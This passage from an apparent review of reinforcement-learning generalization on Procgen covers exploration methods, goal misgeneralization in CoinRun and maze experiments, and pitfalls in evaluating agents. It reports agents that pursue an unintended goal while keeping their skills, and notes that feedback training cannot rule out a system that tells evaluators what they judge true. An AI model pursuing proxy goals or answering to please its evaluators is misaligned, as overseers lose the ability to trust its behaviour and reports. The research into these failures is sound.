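Counting visits is impractical when states are images that rarely repeat. For Procgen, Jiang and colleagues built the algorithm EDE, which makes five separate predictions of the return and favours actions for which the predictions differ. It is designed to ignore uncertainty that more experience can't reduce, such as not knowing which level the agent is in. Scores were significantly lower when the agent also explored in response to that uncertainty.

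EDE's median test score was almost three times that of the algorithm it was based on. The table compares EDE with PPO after 25 million steps. Each cell gives the score on training levels, then on new ones.

| Game | PPO | EDE |
|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 / 3.7 | 27.5 / 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 / 1.6 | 15.9 / 13.3 |
| Heist | 7.1 / 2.5 | 7.2 / 1.5 |
| Maze | 9.1 / 5.5 | 5.7 / 3.4 |
| Miner | 11.7 / 8.4 | 1.1 / 0.7 |

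In BigFish, EDE did far better than PPO on new levels, but the gap between its training and test scores was about the same as PPO's, so it had mainly learned the game better. In Heist, EDE matched PPO on the training levels and did worse on the test levels, so its exploration did not help it generalize. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Heist, Maze and Miner require long-term planning, which remains hard for methods that choose actions by estimated return.

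They also tried telling an agent which training level it was in. This did not improve its training score, so they concluded that not knowing the level may not be the main obstacle in training. The result doesn't contradict Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, whose argument is about new levels.

### Exploring during the test

*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* instead improves how the agent explores on the new level. Its algorithm, ExpGen, trains ten ordinary policies to earn reward and one policy only to explore. The exploring policy has memory and earns a reward for reaching views unlike those it has already seen in the episode.

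On a new level, ExpGen follows the ordinary policies when enough of them agree on an action (six of the ten in Maze, eight in Heist). Otherwise, the exploring policy takes over for a random number of steps. The random number keeps the agent from going back and forth between two places because the ordinary policies send it one way and the exploring policy sends it back.

The method works because exploring carries over to new levels much better than seeking reward. After training on 200 Maze levels, the exploring policy scored 1.7% lower on new levels, while a reward-seeking policy scored 38.8% lower. The researchers suggest that an agent can memorize the route to a reward, but that exploration is more varied and harder to memorize.

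Giving the agent memory did not help it generalize in Maze, where PPO scored 5.4 on new levels with memory and 5.6 without. The researchers also trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes in which it could see only its own position. It solved 85% of the training mazes by using its memory to work out which one it was in, but it did no better than a random policy on new mazes.

### Understanding new levels or searching them

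A higher test score can mean that the agent understands new levels better, or that it searches them better. In the door example, an agent that remembers its failures always gets out, but it reads the picture no better than the agent that always chooses A.

ExpGen's results in Maze show how much search can contribute. The researchers kept the ordinary policies but replaced the exploring policy with random actions.

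| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| Ten policies, random actions when they disagree | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| LEEP | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| Ten policies, learned exploration when they disagree (ExpGen) | 9.6 | 8.2 |

In Maze, ExpGen scored 2.6 points higher than PPO, but only 0.6 points higher when its exploration was made random. Most of the gain therefore came from better exploration. Exploration alone could not have been enough, because the exploring policy learns to avoid the cheese, since reaching it would end the episode and prevent the agent from seeing anything new. The ordinary policies still have to recognize the way to the cheese once the agent has moved somewhere more familiar.

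*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* gives a theoretical reason why searching may generalize well to new levels. In its Procgen experiments, the human demonstrators could see only the area around the player, so they had to search. The agent that copied them saw the whole screen. The researchers proved a limit on how far such an agent can fall short of the best policy for each task. One part of the limit grows with $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $I$ is how much information about the task the demonstrator used and $m$ is the number of tasks demonstrated. Halving that information reduces this part as much as doubling the number of tasks. The benefit can shrink if the restricted view makes the demonstrator perform worse.

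Exploration during training is more likely to improve the agent's understanding. In the grid experiment, the agent did not search during the test and took the action with the highest estimated return, but it had been able to visit the test's starting square during training. A maze with different walls contains situations that the agent could not have reached in training.

Later studies separate these two cases. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that collecting and reusing more varied experience helped on both reachable and unreachable tasks, and attributes the improvement to the representations the network learned. *Explore-Go* (2024) also argues that part of the benefit of exploration comes from better representations.

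*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) compares training on extra states to altering the training images. Even states that the best policy would never visit can teach the network which features matter, and this may help in places it could not have reached. The paper proposes the Explore-Go method to reduce the risk that the agent learns from inaccurate return estimates in these extra states.

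Test scores alone rarely show whether an agent understands a new level or is just good at searching it. Researchers could also report how often an agent's first choice is right, or how much longer its route is than the shortest one. An agent that understands a new maze should go almost straight to the cheese and reach it sooner than one that searches well.

Search is a useful skill, since a robot in an unfamiliar building may have no better option. But *Explore to Generalize* warns that exploring during a test could be disastrous where one wrong action does serious harm. The paper suggests having the policies also estimate how bad each action would be, so that the agent can avoid the dangerous ones. An agent trained on only a few levels may be uncertain about those estimates too.

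## When training levels fit more than one goal

Training on more levels can teach an agent to use each level's layout, but it doesn't help the agent distinguish the intended goal from another goal that earns the same reward on every level. In CoinRun, as Cobbe and colleagues designed it, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that heads for the coin and one that simply goes right earn the same reward on every training level.

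### The moved coin

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) tested which of the two goals an agent learns. The researchers trained agents with PPO on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random places that the agent could still reach. The agents avoided obstacles and enemies competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end, collecting it only when they happened to run into it.

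Langosco, Koch and colleagues renamed this kind of failure "goal misgeneralization" in the 2022 version of their paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but earns little reward because it acts as if it were pursuing a different goal. "Goal" here describes behaviour in a way that helps predict what the agent will do, and doesn't imply that the network stores a goal.

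Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with memory and a pool of nearly 100 million training levels. Their agents also ran to the end of the level, so a shortage of training levels was not the cause. When the researchers made the coin invisible, the agents' test scores hardly changed, so the agents had probably been collecting coins by accident.

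The moved-coin test satisfies the principle of unchanged optimality, since a policy that heads for the coin is best on every training and test level. But that policy is not the only one that is best in training. If $\Pi^*_{train}$ is the set of policies that are optimal on all training levels and $\Pi^*_{test}$ is the same for the test levels, the principle requires only that the two sets overlap:

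$$\Pi^*_{train} \cap \Pi^*_{test} \neq \emptyset.$$

For training rewards alone to guarantee a good test result, every policy that is optimal in training would also have to be optimal in the test:

$$\Pi^*_{train} \subseteq \Pi^*_{test}.$$

CoinRun meets the first condition but not the second, because "go right" belongs to $\Pi^*_{train}$ and not to $\Pi^*_{test}$.

Koch and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin in a random place 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time, and counted how often each agent reached the end of the level without the coin in the test. Placing the coin randomly 2% of the time cut this rate by about two thirds, and the rate fell further as random placement became more common. But the agents died or got stuck more often, possibly because chasing a coin takes more skill than running right.

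### Mazes, keys and chests

Researchers trained an agent in Procgen mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the agent still went to the corner.

In another experiment, an agent collected keys and used them to open chests. Only opening a chest earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test mazes reversed this ratio. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

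An agent may not have learned any single goal. PPO trains a network with two outputs. One chooses actions, and the other, called the critic, estimates future reward. Koch and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 CoinRun images. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, but the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent acting on it would have stopped there. But in all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The policy had learned to go right, even though the critic had learned to assign a high value to the wall.

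### Failures of skill and failures of goal

An agent can also fail a new level because its skills don't carry over. Langosco and colleagues give the example of a CoinRun agent that can no longer play properly when the game's contrast is altered.

A skilful agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an unskilled one. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in a certain order and lost reward for each wrong sphere. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of skill. When they gave it a partner that always chose wrong spheres, it followed the partner competently and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

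Return alone can't separate the two kinds of failure. The table shows invented results for two agents on 100 levels with moved coins.

| Agent | Got the coin | Died or got stuck | Reached the end without the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy, heads for the coin | 59 | 39 | 2 |
| Skilful, goes right | 59 | 6 | 35 |

Both agents have the same return, but the first needs practice at jumping and the second needs different training levels.

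An agent can also earn a fairly high return while pursuing the wrong goal. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a standard agent got the moved coin on 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A scripted policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it on 55.50%, so the agent's result is little evidence that it was seeking the coin. Its small lead probably came from avoiding monsters and pits. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

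These results raise the question of how low a return must be to count as a failure. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directed behaviour but not low reward. Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test environment, and otherwise count the failure as one of skill.

Researchers have several ways to tell the two kinds of failure apart:

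- *Counting outcomes.* Koch and colleagues recorded deaths separately from levels in which the agent reached the end without the coin.
- *Scoring the other goal.* Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured the return that their agents would have earned if the unintended goal had been the real one. A high score on the unintended goal and a low score on the real one indicate that the agent's skills are intact.
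- *Changing what the agent gains.* *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) asks whether the agent would act differently if it were certain to get the coin anyway. If it wouldn't, getting the coin was not the reason for its behaviour.
- *Comparing explanations of a path.* Koch and colleagues calculated how well two accounts fit an agent's path through a grid, one in which it heads for some square and one in which it reacts only to the cell in front of it. A policy that went to the goal's old position had a probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed. One that wandered until it met a memorized route had a probability of 0.07. The researchers consider this calculation impractical in large environments.

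### Could any agent have known?

An obvious objection is that no agent could have learned from training which goal the designer meant. Suppose a second designer wants agents to reach the end of the level and puts a coin there as decoration. The training images and rewards would be identical, so the same algorithm would produce the same agent. An agent that turned back for a moved coin would satisfy the first designer but not the second. On this view, the test measures whether the agent's behavior happens to match the designer's expectations, and a mismatch shouldn't be called a failure.

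Koch and colleagues agree that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to identify the coin as the goal, but argue that this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard. Realistic environments are also likely to contain features that correlate with the reward during training but not later.

Better feedback on the same situations would not remove the ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for systems that answer questions about facts their developers can't observe. No training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. An honest system, which reports what it believes, can earn full reward in training, but so can one that gives whatever answer its evaluators would judge to be true.

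The objection is convincing for CoinRun when the coin never moves, but weaker when training contains evidence about the goal. The agent with the keys received reward only for opening chests, not for picking up keys. The agent that followed a bad partner could see the reward it was losing at each wrong sphere.

Shah and colleagues built another example, a grid world in which agents earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 point when a monster hit them. Shields destroyed monsters but earned no points. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step test episodes, it kept collecting shields after most of the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer apples. Apples and shields had earned different rewards in training, but valuing shields too highly had lowered the agent's score only slightly.

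### What decides which goal an agent learns

When several goals fit the training levels, which one the agent learns depends on the algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to find some solutions before others. A designer who understood this bias could predict the learned goal or change it. Koch and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn goals that are simpler than the real one, easier to recognize, or achieved more often. For example, "go right" is simple because it needs only one kind of movement, and agents find keys more often than they open chests.

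Another experiment tested a choice between colour and shape. An agent trained to reach a yellow gem had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, and almost always went to the star. In a later version, agents trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a more arbitrary cause for this apparent general preference for colour. They first noticed that shrinking the images to the size the agent sees made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They then built a simpler maze where both shapes were always visible and trained more than 1,000 agents.

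The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid. Most of the first 100 agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. The agents differed only in their random training seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that much of the apparent preference for colour comes from which grid an agent happens to rely on.

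They also measured how often an agent reaches an object by accident. On its way to a yellow line, an agent stepped on a second, invisible object about 20% of the time. An agent that reaches one object first in 80% of mazes therefore shows a full preference for it.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied how the order of training affects an agent's goals. The researchers trained 298 agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Many of the agents then trained on a second object. The researchers tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

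The agents' choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and modelled the probability that the agent prefers object A to object B as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, because each training maze had only one object that earned a reward.

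Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour, the reverse of Koch and colleagues' result. The difference may come from the images, because Brown and Young's were 128 by 128 pixels, twice Procgen's resolution in each direction, and showed mazes of only eight by eight cells.

Goals from the first stage of training often survived the second. To explain this, Brown and Young built a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed level and divides the increase among its features. A simplified version, in which all features are equally easy to learn and the fixed level is 4, works like this:

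| Training so far | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 |

After the first stage, a red ring is already worth 2 because it is red. The second stage only has to add 2 more, 1 to red and 1 to ring. The agent therefore values crosses more than rings, even though it trained on a ring last. Given a blue cross and a blue ring, it should choose the cross about 2.7 times as often. Reversing the two stages would reverse this preference.

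Brown and Young found all three effects in their real agents. Old values persisted, a feature shared by both goals became stronger, and the shared feature held back learning about the new feature. Their full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others and lets training on one feature affect another. After fitting the model only to agents trained in one stage, they could predict the preferences of agents trained in two.

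The order of training seems to matter less than the example suggests, since a version of the model that ignored order did almost as well. Each agent had only one random seed. Brown and Young argue that the many similar training sequences serve much the same purpose as repeated seeds, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results are a reason to be cautious about any individual agent.

### Adding levels that separate the goals

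The most direct remedy is to include training levels where the two goals require different actions. Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last 20% of each CoinRun level. Agents trained this way collected coins anywhere in the level, even where they had never seen one. In the game with apples and shields, training on 100-step episodes was enough, because the agent then experienced times without monsters.

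A few training levels that separate the goals may not be enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why, using returns scaled from 0 to 1. If a share $\alpha$ of the training levels separates the goals, an agent that perfectly pursues the wrong goal has an average return at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. When that share is 1%, the gap is at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return could produce an agent that pursues either goal.

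The tests used three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in one corner of a maze, and agents needed about 10% of training levels to have it elsewhere before they reliably went for it. A version with keys and chests also needed about 10%. In the third, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and about 1% of levels with the two apart was enough for agents to learn to seek the cheese instead of the dish.

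Choosing levels by regret can give rare levels more influence on training. An agent that always goes to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so a method that favours high-regret levels will train it on more of those levels. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of the original levels were of this kind. The strongest method, which also edited existing levels and used the best possible return on each, worked in all three tasks even when only 0.001% of the original levels separated the goals.

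That method was given the best possible return, which designers usually don't know. When it had to estimate that return from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary random sampling in the task with keys and chests. The approach also needs a generator or editor that can produce the right levels. Shah and colleagues warn that designers may not foresee which unchanging features of training will matter. For example, a designer who doesn't think of moving the coin won't build a generator that does so.

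### Asking which goal is meant

An agent could instead ask for help when the goal is unclear. Shah and colleagues suggest training several models that fit the same data and asking a person whenever the models disagree. This could work for Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents, whose preferences varied with the seed. It would not help in CoinRun if every model learned to go right, because they would all agree.

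In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a standard CoinRun agent ask for help when it was uncertain which action to take. A second agent, trained with moved coins, then chose the action. This improved the results, but the first agent usually asked only when it reached the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some of the help came earlier.

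To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies, directly on the test levels, to decide when to ask for help. The first received the game's images, and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the original agent's internal representation of the images, and asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%). It tended to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. The researchers infer that the original agent's network didn't represent the coin at all. If so, the agent couldn't detect that the coin was in an unusual place.

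Armstrong and colleagues had more success by asking a person which goal was intended. Their algorithm, ACE, compared the training images with unrewarded images from 50 levels with moved coins and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at one example of each and picked the coin. After further training with the coin reward, the agent got the coin on 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued the average of the two rewards, without human input, got it on 65.42%.

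ACE practised on levels with moved coins for 100,000 steps, so this was not a zero-shot test. Because it never received the true reward on those levels, the improvement shows how much a single answer can help once an agent has identified the right question. Without images of a coin away from the wall, ACE would have had much less evidence that it needed to ask a question.

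## Reading a generalization score

In CoinRun, a scripted policy that never looked at the screen got the moved coin on more than half of the levels. A return therefore means little without knowing what an agent could score without understanding the game. The generalization gap also means little by itself, because an agent that acts at random scores about the same on new levels as on training levels and so has a gap close to zero.

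### Why the gap needs other numbers

The gap between training and test scores can be small even when both scores are poor. Keshari trained CoinRun agents for 8 million steps and measured average returns of 5.74 on training levels and 5.72 on new ones. The gap is only 0.02, but the coin is worth 10 points, so the agents missed it on more than 40% of the levels in each set.

The training and test levels may also differ in difficulty. If the test levels are easier, the gap shrinks or even becomes negative, although the agent generalizes no better. Kirk and colleagues add that the size of the gap may mean little if the rewards aren't comparable. For example, if every training maze had one piece of cheese and every test maze had three, the gap would reflect both the agent's success and the amount of cheese available.

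A method can narrow the gap between training and test scores by making the agent worse on the training levels. If it lowers the training score from 9 to 7 and leaves the test score at 5, the gap falls from 4 to 2, but the agent's test score has not improved.

Kirk and colleagues still recommend reporting the gap alongside the test score. Benchmark games are often very different from the tasks people eventually want an agent to do, so someone choosing an algorithm for a new task may prefer one whose performance drops less, even if another has a higher test score.

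### Procgen's normalized return

Scores in different games also need a common scale. In the easy version of Procgen, a near-perfect agent earns about 64 points in StarPilot and 10 in CoinRun. To average over games, Cobbe and colleagues convert each return $R$ with two constants per game:

$$R_{norm} = \frac{R - R_{min}}{R_{max} - R_{min}}.$$

$R_{min}$ is the score of an agent trained with its observations masked out, which shows what an agent can earn without seeing the game. $R_{max}$ is the highest possible score, which the rules determine for 11 of the 16 games. For CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber, $R_{max}$ is the average, over many generated levels, of the highest reward available on each. For StarPilot and FruitBot, the score of a PPO agent after 8 billion training steps serves as $R_{max}$, because it looked very close to optimal.

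In the easy version of Miner, $R_{min}$ is 1.5 and $R_{max}$ is 13, so a return of 5.93 gives a normalized score of (5.93 − 1.5)/(13 − 1.5), or 0.39. The constants depend on the difficulty setting, so a return of 3.5 in Heist gives a score of 0 on the easy setting and 0.19 on the hard one.

A normalized score of zero matches a blind agent, not a random one. A blind CoinRun agent can still learn that moving right tends to earn reward, and it scores 5 points. Keshari's random agent scored only 3.28 on new levels, a normalized score of −0.34.

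Many papers instead divide each score by PPO's score in the same game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) finds that a few games then dominate the average, and recommends normalizing with Procgen's constants. In BigFish, for example, EDE's test score of 22.1 is about six times PPO's 3.7. In the average, that ratio could outweigh several games in which EDE did worse than PPO.

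### A random agent on the same levels

Published constants come from other levels and other test procedures, so Keshari measured a random floor directly. For each of eight Procgen games in the easy setting, Keshari trained six PPO agents on 200 levels for 8 million steps, about a third of the usual training. Three used the IMPALA network, and three used a variant that combines image features at several scales.

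Keshari then tested each finished agent for 384 episodes on the training levels and 384 on a set of 100 held-out levels. A random agent, which chose each of the 15 actions equally often, played the same levels under the same procedure. Measuring this baseline took only minutes.

The test used two ways of choosing actions. A *sampled* agent draws each action from its policy's probability distribution, as in training. A *greedy* agent always takes the most probable action. The table shows average returns on held-out levels, with Procgen's $R_{min}$ for comparison.

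| Game | Random agent | Blind agent ($R_{min}$) | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 2.5 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | −1.5 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 1 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 1.5 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.5 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 0.5 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 3.5 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

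The sampled agents clearly beat the random agent in StarPilot, FruitBot, CoinRun, Miner and Dodgeball. In BigFish and BossFight, the two networks performed so differently that six runs were not enough to tell whether the sampled agents beat the random one. In Heist, Keshari could not distinguish the sampled agents from the random one.

An agent can beat the random agent without using what it sees. In Dodgeball, the sampled agents scored more than twice as much as the random agent but less than the blind one, so their score is little evidence that they were using what they saw.

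Heist gives 10 points for completing a level and nothing otherwise. The sampled agents completed about 29% of the held-out levels, the random agent 32% and the greedy agents 5%.

Keshari also trained Heist agents for 25 million steps. These runs used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so the length of training was not the only change.

| Heist, sampled actions | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap |
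|---|---|---|---|
| After 8 million steps | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| After 25 million steps | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |
| Random agent | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |

The agents became much better at their training levels but did no better than chance on new ones. The gap of 3.94 alone doesn't show whether any of their skill carried over. The random agent's gap of 0.39 is small enough to be noise.

PPO also scored low in Heist in other studies. In the ExpGen comparison, it scored 2.54 on new levels after training on 200 levels, and Keshari reads a final score of about 2 from Cobbe and colleagues' graph. The test procedures differed, but both scores are below Keshari's floor.

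A smaller generalization gap is weak evidence of better generalization when neither method clearly beats a random agent on held-out levels. After 25 million steps in Heist, the IMPALA network had a gap of 4.47 and the multiscale network had a gap of 3.41, a statistically significant difference. But their held-out returns were about 2.7 and 3.3, respectively, compared with 3.15 for a random agent.

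### Sampled or greedy actions

In Miner, agents that sampled their actions scored five times as much as the random agent. When the same networks always took the most probable action, they scored below the random agent in all six runs. A researcher could report the same trained agent as competent or as worse than chance, depending on the line of test code that selects actions.

No simple correction converts scores from sampled actions into scores from greedy actions, because which is higher depends on the game. Sampling gave higher scores in Miner, CoinRun and Heist, but greedy actions did better in all six FruitBot runs and in five of the six BossFight runs. The choice also changes the generalization gap, which in Heist after 8 million steps was 1.54 with sampled actions and 0.71 with greedy ones. The greedy agents' smaller gap doesn't indicate better generalization, because they scored below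 the random agent on both training and test levels.

One likely reason is that a greedy agent can get stuck repeating a failed action, like the agent that always chose door A. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) reports that a team in a 2020 Procgen competition noticed this. The team also thought that ordinary sampling was too random in unfamiliar levels and killed the agent early. It therefore made the agent choose likelier actions more often while keeping some randomness, which improved scores in every game.

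Duplicate actions could also distort a greedy agent's choices. In Miner, three of the 15 actions all move the player left. Suppose a policy gives each of these a probability of 0.2 and gives "up" 0.3. The total probability of moving left is 0.6, but a greedy agent goes up because it picks the single most probable action.

To test this explanation, Keshari added the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the most probable one. The agent then chose a different kind of action on 38% of steps in Miner and 73% in Heist, but its scores did not improve. The result fits the idea that greedy agents get stuck, but doesn't prove it. Keshari identified the equivalent actions during random play, and some may have different effects in situations only a trained agent reaches.

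### High entropy does not prove that training failed

The two ways of choosing actions differ most when a policy spreads its probability widely. Entropy measures this spread:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln \pi(a),$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of action $a$. Entropy is 0 when the agent always takes the same action and $\ln 15 \approx 2.71$ when it chooses all 15 equally often. A researcher might take high entropy as a sign that an agent hasn't finished learning.

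Keshari tested such a warning with a threshold of 2.0. It flagged six of the eight games, including Miner (2.09) and FruitBot (2.08), where the sampled agents scored far above chance.

Duplicate actions explain part of the problem. An agent that always moves left in Miner still has an entropy of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ if it splits its choices evenly among the three left actions. To find the duplicates, Keshari copied 400 situations from each game, tried every action in each situation, and compared the resulting images and rewards. The games had only 4 to 11 distinct actions, and duplicates accounted for 32% to 66% of the measured entropy.

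After duplicate actions were merged in each situation and the threshold was rescaled, only CoinRun and Heist still triggered the high-entropy warning, but the CoinRun agents scored above chance. PPO's entropy bonus also keeps entropy high. Keshari therefore treats high entropy as a reason to compare an agent's score with a random agent's, not as proof that training failed.

### How published code tests agents

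Keshari also read the test code of 12 Procgen projects released between 2019 and 2025. Eleven test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample actions for PPO and similar agents. In nine of these, the code that runs the test doesn't explicitly specify sampling. Three rely on a default setting, and six reuse the procedure that chooses actions in training.

Those six projects also report test scores as running averages collected during training. No training happens on the test episodes, but the average covers several versions of the policy, so it doesn't describe any single agent. The training scores are computed the same way, so the comparison is consistent. Keshari doesn't claim that any published score is wrong and didn't measure how much the running averages differ from a test of the final agent.

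The study's agents were weak. Their average normalized score on new levels was 0.19 after 8 million steps, partly because the training omitted the usual rescaling of rewards. Agents trained for longer may favor one action more strongly at each step, which should bring their sampled and greedy scores closer together. The study also covers only one algorithm and half of Procgen's games, usually with three runs per network. Keshari wrote the analysis plan after seeing a first set of results, so it protects less against chance findings than a plan made in advance.

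### Random test levels and selected scores

Unless a researcher fixes the random seed, Procgen picks a different subset of levels each time the test runs. Keshari compared the two Heist networks' held-out returns on three such subsets. Although the networks had not changed, the difference between them had a p-value of 0.028 on one subset, which many researchers would call significant, and 0.27 on another. Keshari recommends fixing the seed and averaging over several subsets, without treating repeated tests of one trained network as independent evidence.

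Scores also rise if researchers report the best result instead of the final one. Agarwal and colleagues found an example in Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows about two hours of play for training. An algorithm called CURL appeared to beat an older one called DER, but CURL's published scores came from a procedure similar to taking the maximum. When Agarwal and colleagues applied that procedure to DER, DER scored far above CURL's published result.

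### How many training runs?

Testing a trained agent on thousands of episodes measures that agent precisely but doesn't show how another run of the same algorithm would turn out. Agarwal and colleagues found that most papers used 3 to 10 runs per game. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k and repeatedly drew small groups of runs. The median score varied so much between groups that a paper's ranking of two algorithms could easily be wrong. Comparing medians reliably took roughly 50 to 100 runs, far more than most projects can run.

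They recommend reporting a range instead of a single number. Suppose a researcher has five runs on each of 16 games:

1. For each game, draw five runs at random from the five available, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the overall score from the 80 runs drawn.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

This is a stratified bootstrap confidence interval, where "stratified" means that the draws are separate for each game. Agarwal and colleagues prefer the interquartile mean for the overall score, partly because it varies less than the median when there are few runs. Cobbe and colleagues had chosen the ordinary mean for Procgen because they designed the games to be similarly difficult and saw no need to guard against outliers.

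Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how likely one algorithm is to beat another in a randomly chosen game. For each game, they calculated the chance that a single run of the first outscores a single run of the second, then averaged across games. They compared six algorithms this way, using ten runs of each on every Procgen game. Several published improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance of holding. UCB-DrAC, which its designers had presented as better than another algorithm, PLR, had only a 40% to 50% chance of beating it. The measure ignores the size of an improvement, so an algorithm that wins often may win by very little.

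An algorithm can be unreliable even when the interval around its average score is narrow. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. In one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of the PPO runs failed. More runs would narrow the interval around the average without making failures rarer. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend also reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs. Five runs are too few to estimate that range well.

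*Position* (2024) estimates that reliably identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds or thousands of runs for each algorithm in each environment. With five runs, even good statistics often can't separate two similar methods.

### Tuning on the test levels

Researchers also have to choose hyperparameters, the settings of a training algorithm, such as how much the network changes after each batch of experience. If they pick the settings with the best test score, that score is no longer a fair estimate of performance on new levels.

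Suppose 30 settings are equally good, with a true score of 0.60, and the random error in each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.03. On average, the highest of the 30 measured scores will be about 0.66, so a researcher who reports it will overstate the true score by about 0.06 through luck alone.

In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) found that settings can also overfit to the random seeds of the training runs used for tuning, and that researchers rarely report which seeds they used for tuning and which for the final test. They recommend keeping the two sets separate. With generated levels, researchers can take the same precaution by setting aside a third group of levels for tuning, which is easy because the generator can always make more.

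*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026), which trained 36,000 image and text classifiers, suggests that tuning on test data may do limited harm in some cases. Compared with tuning on separate data, it raised scores on all five benchmarks, but the gain was often smaller than the variation from other random sources. The ranking of models barely changed when all of them were tuned on test data, but comparisons were unfair when only some were.

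This probably does not apply fully to reinforcement learning, where results vary more between runs and a lucky run is therefore more likely to decide which settings score best. In Tanaka and Mahmood's comparison, PPO and DQN agents varied much more than ordinary classifiers. Even if the rankings stay the same, the inflated test score would still make the generalization gap look too small.

### Hidden games in the 2020 competition

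The 2020 Procgen competition hid whole games, not just test levels. Participants submitted training code instead of trained agents, and the organizers ran it on their own computers. They used the 16 public games and four that participants could not access: Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone. The code had to train a new agent for each game, so the hidden games tested whether a training method worked beyond the games its designers had used, not whether a trained agent could play an unfamiliar game.

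For the generalization prize, each agent trained on 200 levels for 8 million steps and then played 1,000 randomly chosen levels. For a separate learning efficiency prize, agents trained for the same number of steps but on an unlimited supply of levels. The table shows average normalized scores for three entries.

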